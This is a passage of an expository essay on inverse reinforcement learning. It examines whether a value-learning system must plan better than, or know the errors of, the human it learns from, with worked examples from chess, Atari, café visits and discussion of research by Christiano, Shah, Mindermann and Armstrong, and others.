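The objection can also mean that the learner must know where the expert goes wrong (the error claim). To do better than the expert, a learner has to treat some actions as mistakes, but demonstrations don't label them. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI alignment researcher, describes a graduate student who plans badly, works frantically before a deadline and misses it. A learner that assumed the student was acting optimally might conclude that graduate students like missing deadlines. Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that accuracy is a good test of a model meant to imitate people, but doesn't identify which part of their decisions is good. The error claim doesn't require the learner to be the better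 planner, just as a passenger who can't drive may still know that the driver always misses the same exit.

Finally, it can mean that the learner must be powerful before it has learned any values (the power claim). This claim has three premises: only a very capable system could make sense of human behaviour in general, such a system would become this capable before it learned values, and it could do serious harm in the meantime. Mitchell argues that machines need humanlike concepts first, which supports something like the first premise, but the other two need separate arguments.

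The planning claim is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can measure how much planning a method does and how well it infers goals.

### How much planning the inference takes

The methods described so far support the planning claim. Abbeel and Ng's loop computes a best policy in every round, and the Bayesian formula contains the value of each action to someone who chooses perfectly afterwards. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, most IRL algorithms alternate between two coupled steps, as Abbeel and Ng's loop does. Models of how people infer one another's goals often work in a similar way. For example, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a system that uses an optimal planner to find the best route to each candidate goal, then favours the goals that the observed actions approach most directly.

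In these methods, a learner that uses the Boltzmann formula exactly has to plan better than a fallible expert, not merely as well. The formula allows for the expert's mistakes, but it compares each one with what a perfect planner would have achieved.

This can take a great deal of computation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Gokul Swamy and colleagues criticize traditional IRL for turning the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into the repeated solution of a much harder one. They prove that on some tasks the usual algorithms need a number of trial actions that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even to come within half the maximum reward of the expert. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences to try. But efficient planners exist for some problems, such as finding a route on a road map.

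Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much computation Bayesian IRL needs in a simulated computer-security task, in which an intruder had one of 20 possible goals and the servers could be in about 10³⁰ states. Their version spent five hours preparing a policy for each goal. This was far too little planning, and it then identified the right goal 5 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

### A queen sacrifice

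Chess shows how a lack of skill can mislead a learner. Suppose a player gives up her queen and forces checkmate three moves later. The learner watching her knows the rules but judges positions only by material, in which a queen counts for 9 points. It starts out 99 per cent confident that she wants to win and gives 1 per cent to the possibility that she wants to lose. When she sacrificed the queen, she could have played a quiet move that lost nothing. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 0.5, so the probability of the sacrifice is

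$$\frac{e^{-4.5}}{1+e^{-4.5}}\approx 0.011 \text{ if she wants to win,}\qquad \frac{e^{4.5}}{1+e^{4.5}}\approx 0.989 \text{ if she wants to lose.}$$

Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{wants to lose}\mid\text{sacrifice})=\frac{0.01\times 0.989}{0.01\times 0.989+0.99\times 0.011}\approx 0.48$$

One brilliant move has raised the learner's probability that she is trying to lose from 1 per cent to 48 per cent. If the learner had to finish the game for her now, it would be almost evenly split between playing to win and playing to lose. A stronger learner that foresaw the mate and valued it at 20 points would put the probability that she wants to lose at about one in two million.

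But the weaker learner can avoid the mistake without getting better at chess. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the player sees something it cannot. In that case it can't tell which move serves which goal, so it treats her choice as a coin toss. The overall probability of the sacrifice is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.451 if she wants to win, and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.989 = 0.549 if she wants to lose. These are so close that seeing the sacrifice hardly changes the learner's opinion of what she wants.

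| Learner | Probability of the sacrifice if she wants to win | Probability of the sacrifice if she wants to lose | Probability that she wants to lose, after the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only material | 0.011 | 0.989 | 48% |
| Counts only material, but thinks she probably sees more | 0.451 | 0.549 | 1.2% |
| Sees the mate | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005% |

Three moves later she delivers checkmate, which anyone who knows the rules can recognise. If both weaker learners count checkmate as worth 20 points, and she again had a harmless alternative, the overconfident learner's probability that she wants to lose drops from 48 per cent to 0.004 per cent. The humble learner becomes about as sure that she wants to win as the strong learner was when it saw the sacrifice.

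A humble learner learns less from each move. If a player is trying to lose and keeps giving away 9 points when she could have given away none, the overconfident learner is almost certain of her intention after two such moves. The humble learner needs ten before it considers that intention more likely than not, assuming that its doubt is about the player and not about each move separately. The humble learner also hasn't learned to play like the expert who sacrifices in order to win. It has inferred that the expert wants to win, but it could not have found the sacrifice.

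The learner also needs evidence that the player sees more than it does. A rating or a record of past results would be enough, and reading either takes no skill. A learner that assumed every player had good reasons for puzzling moves would also mistake bad players' errors for good moves.

The harder problem is that many human decisions lack the quick, clear result of a chess game. When a couple move abroad for the sake of their children, an observer may wait years and still not know whether it worked. Where results are slow or ambiguous, a humble learner avoids jumping to the wrong conclusion but may remain uncertain indefinitely.

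### Letting the expert do the searching

A person who could not have found a queen sacrifice in chess can often follow it afterwards, because the player has already ruled out nearly all the alternatives. A learner can benefit from the expert's search in the same way.

Ng and Russell's original method lets the learner confirm that the expert's behaviour is the best possible for a given reward without being able to find that behaviour itself. Its linear inequalities test only whether the expert could do better by changing the action in a single state. This is enough because, by a standard result about Markov decision processes, if no single change improves a policy, no combination of changes does either. However, the method works only for a perfect expert whose whole policy the learner knows.

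Swamy and colleagues need only recorded demonstrations. They compare the states an expert passes through to waypoints along the shortest route through a maze. An ordinary learner begins every attempt at the entrance and must find the whole route by trial and error, while their learner begins its attempts at places the expert reached. In one of their algorithms, the learner first learns what to do at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the start. The number of trial actions needed for each step grows with the cube of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by eight. In the worst case for the traditional methods, doubling the length squares the number of trials.

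The shortcut can make the final policy less reliable. Errors can compound as they do in plain imitation, so the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length, rather than in proportion to it as in traditional IRL. Swamy and colleagues therefore also tried starting some attempts from the expert's states and the rest in the usual way.

They tested the mixture on simulated walking robots and on an ant-like robot in a maze, with 25 demonstrations for each task. To make the walking tasks harder, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. The mixture found good policies significantly faster than a strong conventional method in four of the five environments. Starting every attempt from the expert's states worked best in the mazes, while an even split was better for the walking robots. They suggest that using the expert's states helps most when the main difficulty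 is finding the way.

Their most important result for the planning claim is a proof that, in each round, the learner only has to do as well as the expert under the reward it is considering, rather than find the best policy for that reward. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) calls this "local search" and applies it in a system that builds a model of its environment and uses that model to recover from its own mistakes while running.

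Swamy and colleagues also give an example in which a less reliable learner performs as well as the expert by acting differently. There are three lanes, and the aim is to stay out of the bottom one. The expert always stays in the middle. The learner also stays in its lane, except that at the second step it occasionally slips down one and never climbs back. An imitator starts in the middle because the expert did, so after a slip it gets no reward for the rest of the task. A learner that tests the consequences of its first move finds that it should start by moving up, because a slip then takes it only to the middle lane.

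Most simulators can easily start from an arbitrary state, but this is often impossible outside them, since nobody can put a real robot back into the middle of a fall, for example. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection and suggests making the learner pessimistic about states the expert did not visit, so that it doesn't have to try them all to find out that they are bad. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) mixes the expert's recorded steps into the learner's own training data, so the learner can find out which states are valuable before it reaches them. Learners trained this way reached the expert's level significantly faster on a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

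Other researchers have tried to remove the loop between reward and policy altogether. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reviews several attempts and finds a drawback in each. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues gave the learner a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrations and 0 for anything else, which reveals little about the expert's goals. Divyansh Garg and colleagues estimated the value of each action directly and derived the reward from it, but this reward is not very accurate. Tianwei Ni and colleagues' method works only when the reward depends on the state alone. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses local information in the demonstrations about which nearby actions the expert would favour. A generative model of the expert's actions extracts this information, and the learner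 then recovers the reward from recorded data in a fixed sequence, training each component only once.

Most of this work shows that a learner can match an expert without first being able to solve the task alone. It is weaker evidence that the learner can find out what the expert wants. Christiano remarked on Arbital that Abbeel and Ng's loop is a form of imitation, and this applies to many of the faster methods too. Ng and Russell's check is better evidence that a learner can find out what the expert wants because it tests the reward itself, although only for a perfect expert.

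### Modelling an expert who plans only so far

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduced the computation needed by changing the assumption about how the expert plans. People rarely plan a whole task before they start. They look ahead a little, take a promising step, and then think again. In the model, the expert explores a randomly chosen number of possible states, carries out the resulting partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

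The learner keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the expert acts, the learner gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the expert has reached the end of it, so it never has to compute a complete plan for every goal in advance.

This also lets the learner recognise a goal that the expert fails to reach. In one of their tasks, an agent moves through a maze of locked doors to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key to get a little closer, when it should have fetched two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem. A learner that assumes perfect planning would struggle to explain this, but one that expects the agent to plan only a few steps ahead can infer that it wanted the blue gem.

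Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian IRL on four tasks. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first after three quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per action.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited-search model | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gems in a maze | 3 | 74%, 0.9 seconds | 33%, 154 seconds |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4 seconds | 56%, 64 seconds |
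| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87%, 28 seconds | 5%, 1,069 seconds |
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 seconds | 92%, 0.2 seconds |

The taxi task has only 125 states, so Bayesian IRL could plan it completely, and by this stage it did better than the limited-search model. In the other three tasks, its planner did not finish. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it see the agent's path in advance and concentrate its planning there, its accuracy rose to between 80 and 100 per cent. The limited-search model's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. The test also favoured that model, because many of the paths came from agents that planned exactly as it assumed.

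A further test varied the agents' skill while the learner's assumption about them stayed the same. In the gem maze, the learner assumed that agents estimate distances as if there were no walls. It identified 73 per cent of the goals when the agents did this, 90 per cent when they planned better by using the true distances through the maze, and 80 per cent when they planned perfectly. If the learner had to plan as well as the expert, it should have done worse with the better planners. It did better, probably because competent agents head more directly for what they want. In the block task, however, accuracy fell from 87 per cent with the agents the learner expected to 80 per cent with perfect ones. Both tasks are small puzzles, in which a strong agent has little opportunity to do anything that a weaker planner would find baffling.

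Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to guess the agent's goal at several points along ten paths. The limited-search model's probabilities correlated with their guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. One reason is that Bayesian IRL assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, which often undoes its actions by accident, so the method gave little weight to an agent turning back for a key. Eight people are too few to establish how humans infer goals in general, but the difference is large.

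In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) had the learner infer both what the expert wants and how far ahead the expert plans. They describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one becomes harder to find, even though that route has not become longer. The Boltzmann formula cannot account for this change because it depends only on an action's value, not on how hard that value is to work out. A learner that understood that the agent had trouble finding the route could help by giving it a hint.

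With many planning methods, the learner can test different search budgets in one long search, by comparing the expert's action with the method's answer at each stage. This works because these methods improve their answer step by step. A chess program that has searched 100 positions, for example, has already produced the answers it would have given after 10 or 50.

In a test with simulated agents that searched mazes to depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, the method recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent and could not distinguish the agents. The agents followed Jacob and colleagues' model, so the test mainly shows that the method can recover search depths when its assumptions hold.

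They also applied the method to human chess games. A network trained to imitate human moves, with no search, predicted 42.1 per cent of them. Adding a search of fixed length raised this to 43.6 per cent, and fitting the length to players' ratings raised it to 44.2 per cent. The gains are small, but the fitted searches were longer, as one would expect, for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. Since the players all wanted to win, the experiment measured how they planned without having to infer their goal.

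Part of the planning claim still holds under these models. The learner has to plan as well as the expert it is simulating, though it no longer has to plan perfectly, as it would under the exact Boltzmann formula. To simulate an expert who searches 100 positions, for example, it has to search 100 positions too. A weaker learner has to rely on humility, or on a different kind of evidence.

Planning is only part of the computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable even with limited search, because it would have to add up every plan the expert might have had in mind. Their method is fast because it approximates the answer with about ten hypotheses per goal. It also benefits from a short list of possible goals and an environment in which each action has only one possible outcome, and they name both as limitations. If a person might be pursuing any combination of 20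 goals, there are more than a million combinations. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a follow-up, avoids a fixed list by using observations to generate possible goals. A learner that sees someone put the block "i" on top of "n" may propose the word "pink" and then test it against later moves. This saves computation when the learner proposes the right goal early, but it can't confirm a goal it never proposes.

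### Strong chess engines that predict people badly

Understanding chess players does not seem to be mainly a matter of planning well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested several strong engines on human games and found that they were not good at predicting people's moves. One was an open-source version of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers then trained a version of AlphaZero, called Maia, on human games. It predicted human moves much more accurately than the existing engines, and they could tune it to players of a particular skill level. They trained a separate network to predict when someone is about to make a serious mistake.

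The engines did badly because they look for the best move, and people often play a different one. Much of an engine's strength comes from finding things that people miss, which doesn't help it predict what people will play. Maia relies only on what its network has learned from human games, as *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) explains, and does not look ahead at all.

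Later work also builds on human behaviour. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single model for players of all levels, trained on online games from 2013 to 2023. Its designers tested how well it predicts games between players of unequal skill, and whether its predictions for different levels are consistent with one another. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation* adds an explicit account of how players think, which Maia lacks, and claims a 25 per cent improvement in prediction.

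Maia's success shows that a learner can predict people well without planning ahead, and the engines' failure shows that planning well is not enough to predict them. Similarly, Jacob and colleagues' network made about 95 per cent as many correct predictions without search as with the best search they tried. But the search budgets they fitted to players rose with the players' ratings, which suggests that a learner without search will make more wrong predictions when the expert is very strong.

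Predicting what people do is different from inferring what they want. Maia does not need to infer goals, because nearly everyone in its data is trying to win, but a learner could use models like it to do so. Bayes' theorem requires the probability of an action under each possible goal, and the learner can get this probability either by planning or from experience. Suppose researchers trained one model on ordinary games and another on games in which they had asked the players to lose. A learner could then infer a new player's goal by checking which model better predicts the player's moves. If the ordinary games included enough queen sacrifices, the learner would classify one as something people do when they want to win, even if it could not work out how the sacrifice helps.

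To do this, the learner needs examples of people whose goals it already knows. These are easy to collect when the goal is to win or lose at chess. Nobody has such examples for most of what people value, and IRL was supposed to make them unnecessary.

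## Whether the learner must know where the expert goes wrong

Maia predicts people's chess moves, including their mistakes, so a learner that played the moves Maia predicts would play about as well as people do. To play better, the learner would need some way to identify the mistakes and leave them out. Shah's version of the error claim is roughly that an agent can outperform the process that generated its data only if it understands how that process goes wrong. He accepts that a learner can match an expert without this understanding.

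A learner can avoid some of an expert's mistakes without being told what they are. Suppose a chess player reaches the same position 100 times, and plays the best move 70 times and various bad moves the other 30. A learner that always chooses her most common move will play the best move every time. It only has to assume that she plays the best move more often than any other, which the Boltzmann formula also implies. But if she falls for the same trap 90 times in 100, her most common move is the blunder, and the learner will always repeat it. The error claim is therefore strongest for *systematic* mistakes, which an expert repeats whenever the same circumstances arise.

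### Christiano's "easy" problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano removes every practical difficulty by giving the learner unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he considers it a wide-open problem to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The learner can already predict the person perfectly, so further observation would teach it nothing. It still needs an error model to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which is why he calls the error model "the main affair" of IRL.

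Researchers use simple error models, which mostly add random mistakes to otherwise good choices. Christiano thinks human decisions come from a complicated mix of interacting processes shaped by evolution. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he suspects it is something like reproductive success, which is not what researchers want to learn. He expects that describing how people fall short of their goals will be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely.

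He makes an exception for narrow tasks. People driving from one place to another behave almost rationally, and a simple error model is about right for them. He doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences.

### The dispute over Atari

Christiano defended this argument against Jacob Cannell, a self-described engineer, in the comments on Kaj_Sotala's essay *Concept Safety* (2015). Cannell thought the problem was fairly easy given unlimited computation and perfect data. It could be set up in a few hundred lines of code and solved by searching for the best explanation of human behaviour. He expected the data to matter far more than any assumptions in the code.

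Cannell proposed a test on Atari video games, which DeepMind's program had learned to play by using the score as its reward. One learner would infer a reward from recordings of expert human play, while another would imitate the recordings. The imitator would learn the players' errors and level off at human performance. The IRL learner should discover that the players wanted points, and then play nearly as well as a program that had the score from the start. In a variation, the players would also avoid killing other characters, to test whether the learner could pick up an ethical constraint.

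Christiano agreed that the IRL learner would probably beat the imitator. But he argued that, except in extremely simple environments, existing methods would never reach perfect play, even with unlimited data and computing power. They would end up doing whatever the expert most often does in each situation. One reason is that a reward function can refer to the expert. For example, it might give a point whenever the last action matches what the human would have done. This imitation reward explains the recordings better than the score does, because it also accounts for the expert's mistakes.

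We can work out how much better. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 decisions, 50 of them systematic errors, and the learner assumes that the expert takes the best action 98 per cent of the time. If the reward is the score, each error has a probability of 0.02 and each of the other 950 choices has a probability of 0.98. If the reward is for doing what this human does, all 1,000 choices have a probability of 0.98. The 950 good choices cancel out, and the imitation reward makes the recordings more probable by a factor of

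$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.02}\right)^{50}=49^{50}\approx 3\times 10^{84}, \qquad \ln 49^{50}\approx 195 \text{ nats}\approx 281 \text{ bits}$$

A bit is a factor of two in likelihood, and a nat is a factor of *e*. By Bayes' theorem, the learner will favour the imitation reward unless it considered the score at least 3 × 10⁸⁴ times as probable beforehand. If the learner can choose the best error rate for each reward, 5 per cent for the score and zero for imitation, imitation still leads by 286 bits.

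A common way to favour simple hypotheses can produce a prior that strong. It halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. The score then wins if the imitation reward takes at least 281 bits more to describe, which is only about 35 characters of ordinary text. The shortest imitation reward might be the score plus a list of exceptions that make the errors worthwhile. If the errors follow no pattern, the list has to identify 50 decisions out of 1,000, which takes about 282 bits and almost exactly cancels the imitation reward's advantage.

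Systematic errors follow a pattern, so a rule can replace the list. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe all of a player's bad habits. After 1,000 decisions, the learner still strongly favors the score as the reward. The rule stays the same length, however, while its advantage grows by 281 bits with every further 1,000 decisions, so the learner comes to favor the imitation reward after about 36,000 decisions, or 40 minutes of play at 15 decisions a second. More data therefore leads the learner to the wrong reward, whereas in the café example more mornings corrected a badly chosen α.

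Cannell conceded part of the argument. When he wrote out equations for his proposal, he saw that nothing kept the reward separate from the model of the world, so the reward could be 1 everywhere while the model accounted for everything else. He suggested training the world model first, on data that included situations where nobody acts, and limiting its size to that of the human cortex. He also pointed out that an Atari score is a simple function of what is on the screen.

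Christiano accepted that a strong preference for simple rewards could probably produce perfect play in Atari. But the learner would have to give its data so little weight that it could dismiss some of the human's choices as mistakes. He called this very delicate, and it conflicts with Cannell's original expectation that the data would settle the matter. By the end of the discussion under Kaj_Sotala's essay, Cannell thought IRL, pursued fully, seemed to require reverse engineering the brain. He still considered IRL the most promising way to teach machines values.

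Atari is a favourable case for Cannell because a programmer can make the reward depend only on the current screen, which rules out a reward that gives a point for matching the human's last action. The same restriction would exclude much of what people care about. For example, whether a man riding off on a bicycle is a thief depends on who bought it, and a picture of him riding doesn't show that.

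### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), stated this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner can observe at most the policy π, so it has to find a planner and a reward with p(R) = π.

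Many pairs will do. Take the man who passes café A every morning and walks to café B:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever earns the most | 1 for going to B, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: does whatever earns the least | −1 for going to B, 0 for anything else |
| Fixed policy: goes to B whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

All three pairs predict that he goes to B, and the construction works for any behaviour. Let R_π be the reward that gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. The rational planner, written p_g because it greedily takes the highest immediate reward, then chooses

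$$p_g(R_\pi)(s)=\arg\max_a R_\pi(s,a)=\pi(s)$$

Now define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. The two minus signs cancel, so the anti-rational pair gives the same policy:

$$(-p_g)(-R_\pi)=p_g(R_\pi)=\pi$$

The fixed-policy planner returns π for every reward, including zero, which completes the proof. Because this planner is compatible with every reward, the learner can't rule any of them out. Negating both parts of the true pair also leaves behaviour unchanged, so the learner can't distinguish a person with planner p and reward R from someone with −p and −R, who wants exactly the opposite and fails in exactly the opposite way.

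When the expert is perfect, observing them in more environments can narrow down the reward. That doesn't help here, because each pair reproduces what the person would do in every environment. The possible loss is also large. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

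### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the anti-rational man, far-fetched as he seems. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no program for a compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three pairs in the table. The fixed-policy pair, for instance, needs only an instruction to ignore the reward.

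Suppose the shortest program for a man's entire behaviour is a billion bits long, and each of these conversions adds at most 1,000 bits. The true pair then takes at least 999,999,000 bits, and each of the false pairs takes at most 1,000,001,000. The true pair can therefore be at most 2,000 bits shorter than any of the false ones, but it could be millions of bits longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the true pair is longer, though they offer this only as a conjecture. A reasonable description of a person has to specify how biased they are in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone has to decide how much of each price reflects taste and how much reflects the irrelevant number, and that decision adds information that the behaviour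 doesn't contain. People disagree about what counts as rational in experiments like this, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

Even if the conjecture is false, the learner still can't tell a reward from its opposite, because adding two minus signs makes almost no difference to a program's length. Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the fixed-policy pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's length doesn't exclude it either, because nothing is simpler than a reward of zero. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs in the table, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a man who is perfectly rational on some days and follows a fixed policy on the others.

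The theorem also counts against the idea that the learner has to be smarter than the expert. The learner already has complete information about what the person would ever do, and more computing power wouldn't help it. Mindermann and Armstrong write that current IRL methods can't establish a reasonable reward for a human "no matter how powerful they become". The learner lacks an assumption about people, which it can't get from their behaviour alone.

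### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

If the learner makes the very modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, it can discard the anti-rational and fixed-policy planners. The rational planner remains, and it implies that people want to do everything they do. To reject this planner too, the learner has to assume that people make mistakes, and it needs some idea of what those mistakes are like.

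The Boltzmann formula provides a simple idea of this kind, and Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, use an example to show how it can fail. Alice has nine days to write a paper, and doing the work reduces her reward by 1 unit. Submitting early is slightly better, so a rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice does it on the last day. After she has waited six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes is very confident that the finished paper is worth less than 1 unit to her. When she then does the work, the learner infers that her choices are mostly noise, and its estimate of the paper's value to her returns to roughly where it began.

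A second learner allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give the present far more weight than even the near future. In a simple version, something good or bad *t* days away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value. Every morning, doing the work now seems twice as bad to Alice as doing it tomorrow, so she puts it off. On the ninth day she can't wait any longer without losing the reward, and if she cares enough about the paper, she writes it. The second learner infers her discounting and her goal together, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

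Steinhardt and Evans give other cases in which a wrong assumption leads the learner to infer a strange goal. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that he wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords will appear to enjoy resetting them. A man may take a useless drug because he believes it works, picked up the wrong pill, or wants the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

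A model may predict a person's behavior accurately and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose a woman does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work is right on 99 days. A model that includes her goal but misrepresents how the work contributes to it might be wrong on two days. A programmer who chooses between them by accuracy would then pick the first, even though the second is right about her goal.

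Evans had also worked with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman on learners that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Mindermann and Armstrong cite this work as evidence that the Boltzmann assumption can fail when people err systematically. The approach can handle a bias that the learner's designers thought to include. For example, Alice's second learner inferred her preferences correctly because its designers already knew about procrastination.

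### Learning the errors from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Noah Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan (2019) tried to have the learner discover the biases for itself. They trained a neural network planner together with the reward on the behaviour of simulated agents in small grids, as Shah explained in an interview with Filan. Some agents discounted hyperbolically, either aware or unaware of their own bias. Others overestimated or underestimated the chance that their actions would succeed, and others planned only a short way ahead. The researchers then computed the best policy for each inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward that policy earned.

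Without further assumptions, the inferred rewards scored about zero on average, as random rewards would have. The planner and reward together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward alone was nearly meaningless, as the theorem suggests.

The researchers then tried two ways to fix this. In one, they first trained the network to plan perfectly and then let it change to fit the behaviour, assuming the agent was not too far from perfect. In the other, they gave the learner the true rewards in half of the environments, so that it could learn the agent's biases there and use that knowledge in the rest. Both methods did slightly better than treating the agent as perfect or Boltzmann-rational. Shah had expected the known rewards to help much more than the initial training in planning. The known rewards helped a lot in two conditions and did slight harm in a couple of others, so the average gain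 was small.

The comparison also favoured the new methods because the researchers, for consistency, made the Boltzmann model use the same kind of neural planner, which introduced a lot of error. Shah acknowledged that anyone content with the Boltzmann model could drop that planner and get better results. The experiment is good evidence that the learner needs some assumption about the expert, but weak evidence that it can learn human biases from data.

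By the time of the interview, Shah mostly accepted the case for the Boltzmann formula. It gives every action a reasonable probability and ranks better actions higher, which he thought was what mattered. He expected a learner using it to need more data than one with a correct model of the expert's biases, and to mistake systematic errors for preferences. He was also fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He imagined an assistant that reads, surveys people and checks its plans with them. Watching people perform the task would be much less than a fifth of its work.

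Telling the learner some of the rewards is more realistic than it may seem. Filan described a method from economics in which researchers pay people in lottery tickets. If a woman would rather win than not, two tickets are exactly twice as good for her as one, so the researchers know her reward without knowing how much she values money. They can then look for errors in how she pursues the tickets.

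To use the results in another setting, such as the expert's choice of career, the learner has to assume that the expert makes the same errors there. Shah and his colleagues relied on a similar assumption, that the planner is the same in similar enough environments, and Shah said he could not define it formally.

### How accurate the error model has to be

Joar Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that every error model will be at least slightly wrong, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would also explain how to build a general intelligence. He therefore asks whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. IRL may be workable if it does, but otherwise he thinks researchers should probably give up on it. He thinks the question is worth studying because recordings of behaviour are far more plentiful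 than the human judgements that other reward-learning methods depend on.

The man's choice of café shows that the error can be small or large. With α at 0.5, 82 mornings in 100 at B imply that B is worth 3.0 more to him than A. If a slight habit that the formula doesn't include raises the number of mornings to 83, the inferred difference becomes 3.2, which hardly matters.

Now suppose he prefers B so strongly that he goes there on 999 mornings in 1,000. The learner infers a difference of 13.8. If habit makes him go there on 99,999 mornings in 100,000, the learner infers a difference of 23.0, although habit has changed fewer than one morning in a thousand.

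Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Dragan established a general version of both results in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). In the worst case, small biases can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

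Long delays make a small mistake in the model much worse. Suppose a woman is just willing to give up 1 unit of comfort today for a benefit to her grandchildren in 50 years. If her discount factor is 0.95 a year, the benefit must be worth 13 units to her, but if it is 0.97, the benefit is worth only 4.6. For a benefit one year away, the figures are 1.05 and 1.03. A learner with the wrong discount factor could therefore plan her weekends well but misjudge how much she values the benefit to her grandchildren nearly threefold.

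### A coach and a champion

A learner can improve on the expert without knowing every error the expert makes. If it recognises 20 of the expert's 50 errors and copies the other 30, it does better than the expert. But it may also "correct" something the expert really wanted. For example, a man may visit his father every Sunday even though his father no longer recognises him, and a learner that counted the visits as wasted time might fill his Sundays with something else. If overriding a real preference does four times as much harm as correcting a mistake does good, the learner should override the expert only when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the expert is making a mistake.

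A tennis coach who would lose every set to a champion may still know that the champion serves down the middle too often under pressure. Suppose she wins 48 per cent of break points when she serves down the middle and 60 per cent when she serves wide. Anyone who keeps a tally can see that she should serve wide more often. The coach knows more than the champion about this one habit but is otherwise the weaker player. If being smarter means being more competent overall, the claim that the learner must know where the expert goes wrong doesn't show that the learner has to be smarter.

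The expert may already know about the error. Alice could probably tell the learner that she puts things off. People also write a great deal about their own and each other's mistakes, so a learner trained on text has some of this knowledge from the start. But Mindermann and Armstrong warn against simply accepting people's judgements of themselves. People don't notice some of their own biases, and even the order of the questions can change what they say about their values.

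The coach also knows that the champion wants to win the point, so the results show which serves are mistakes. Someone trying to learn human values doesn't know the goal in advance. If the coach didn't know it either, the tally would only show what the champion does.

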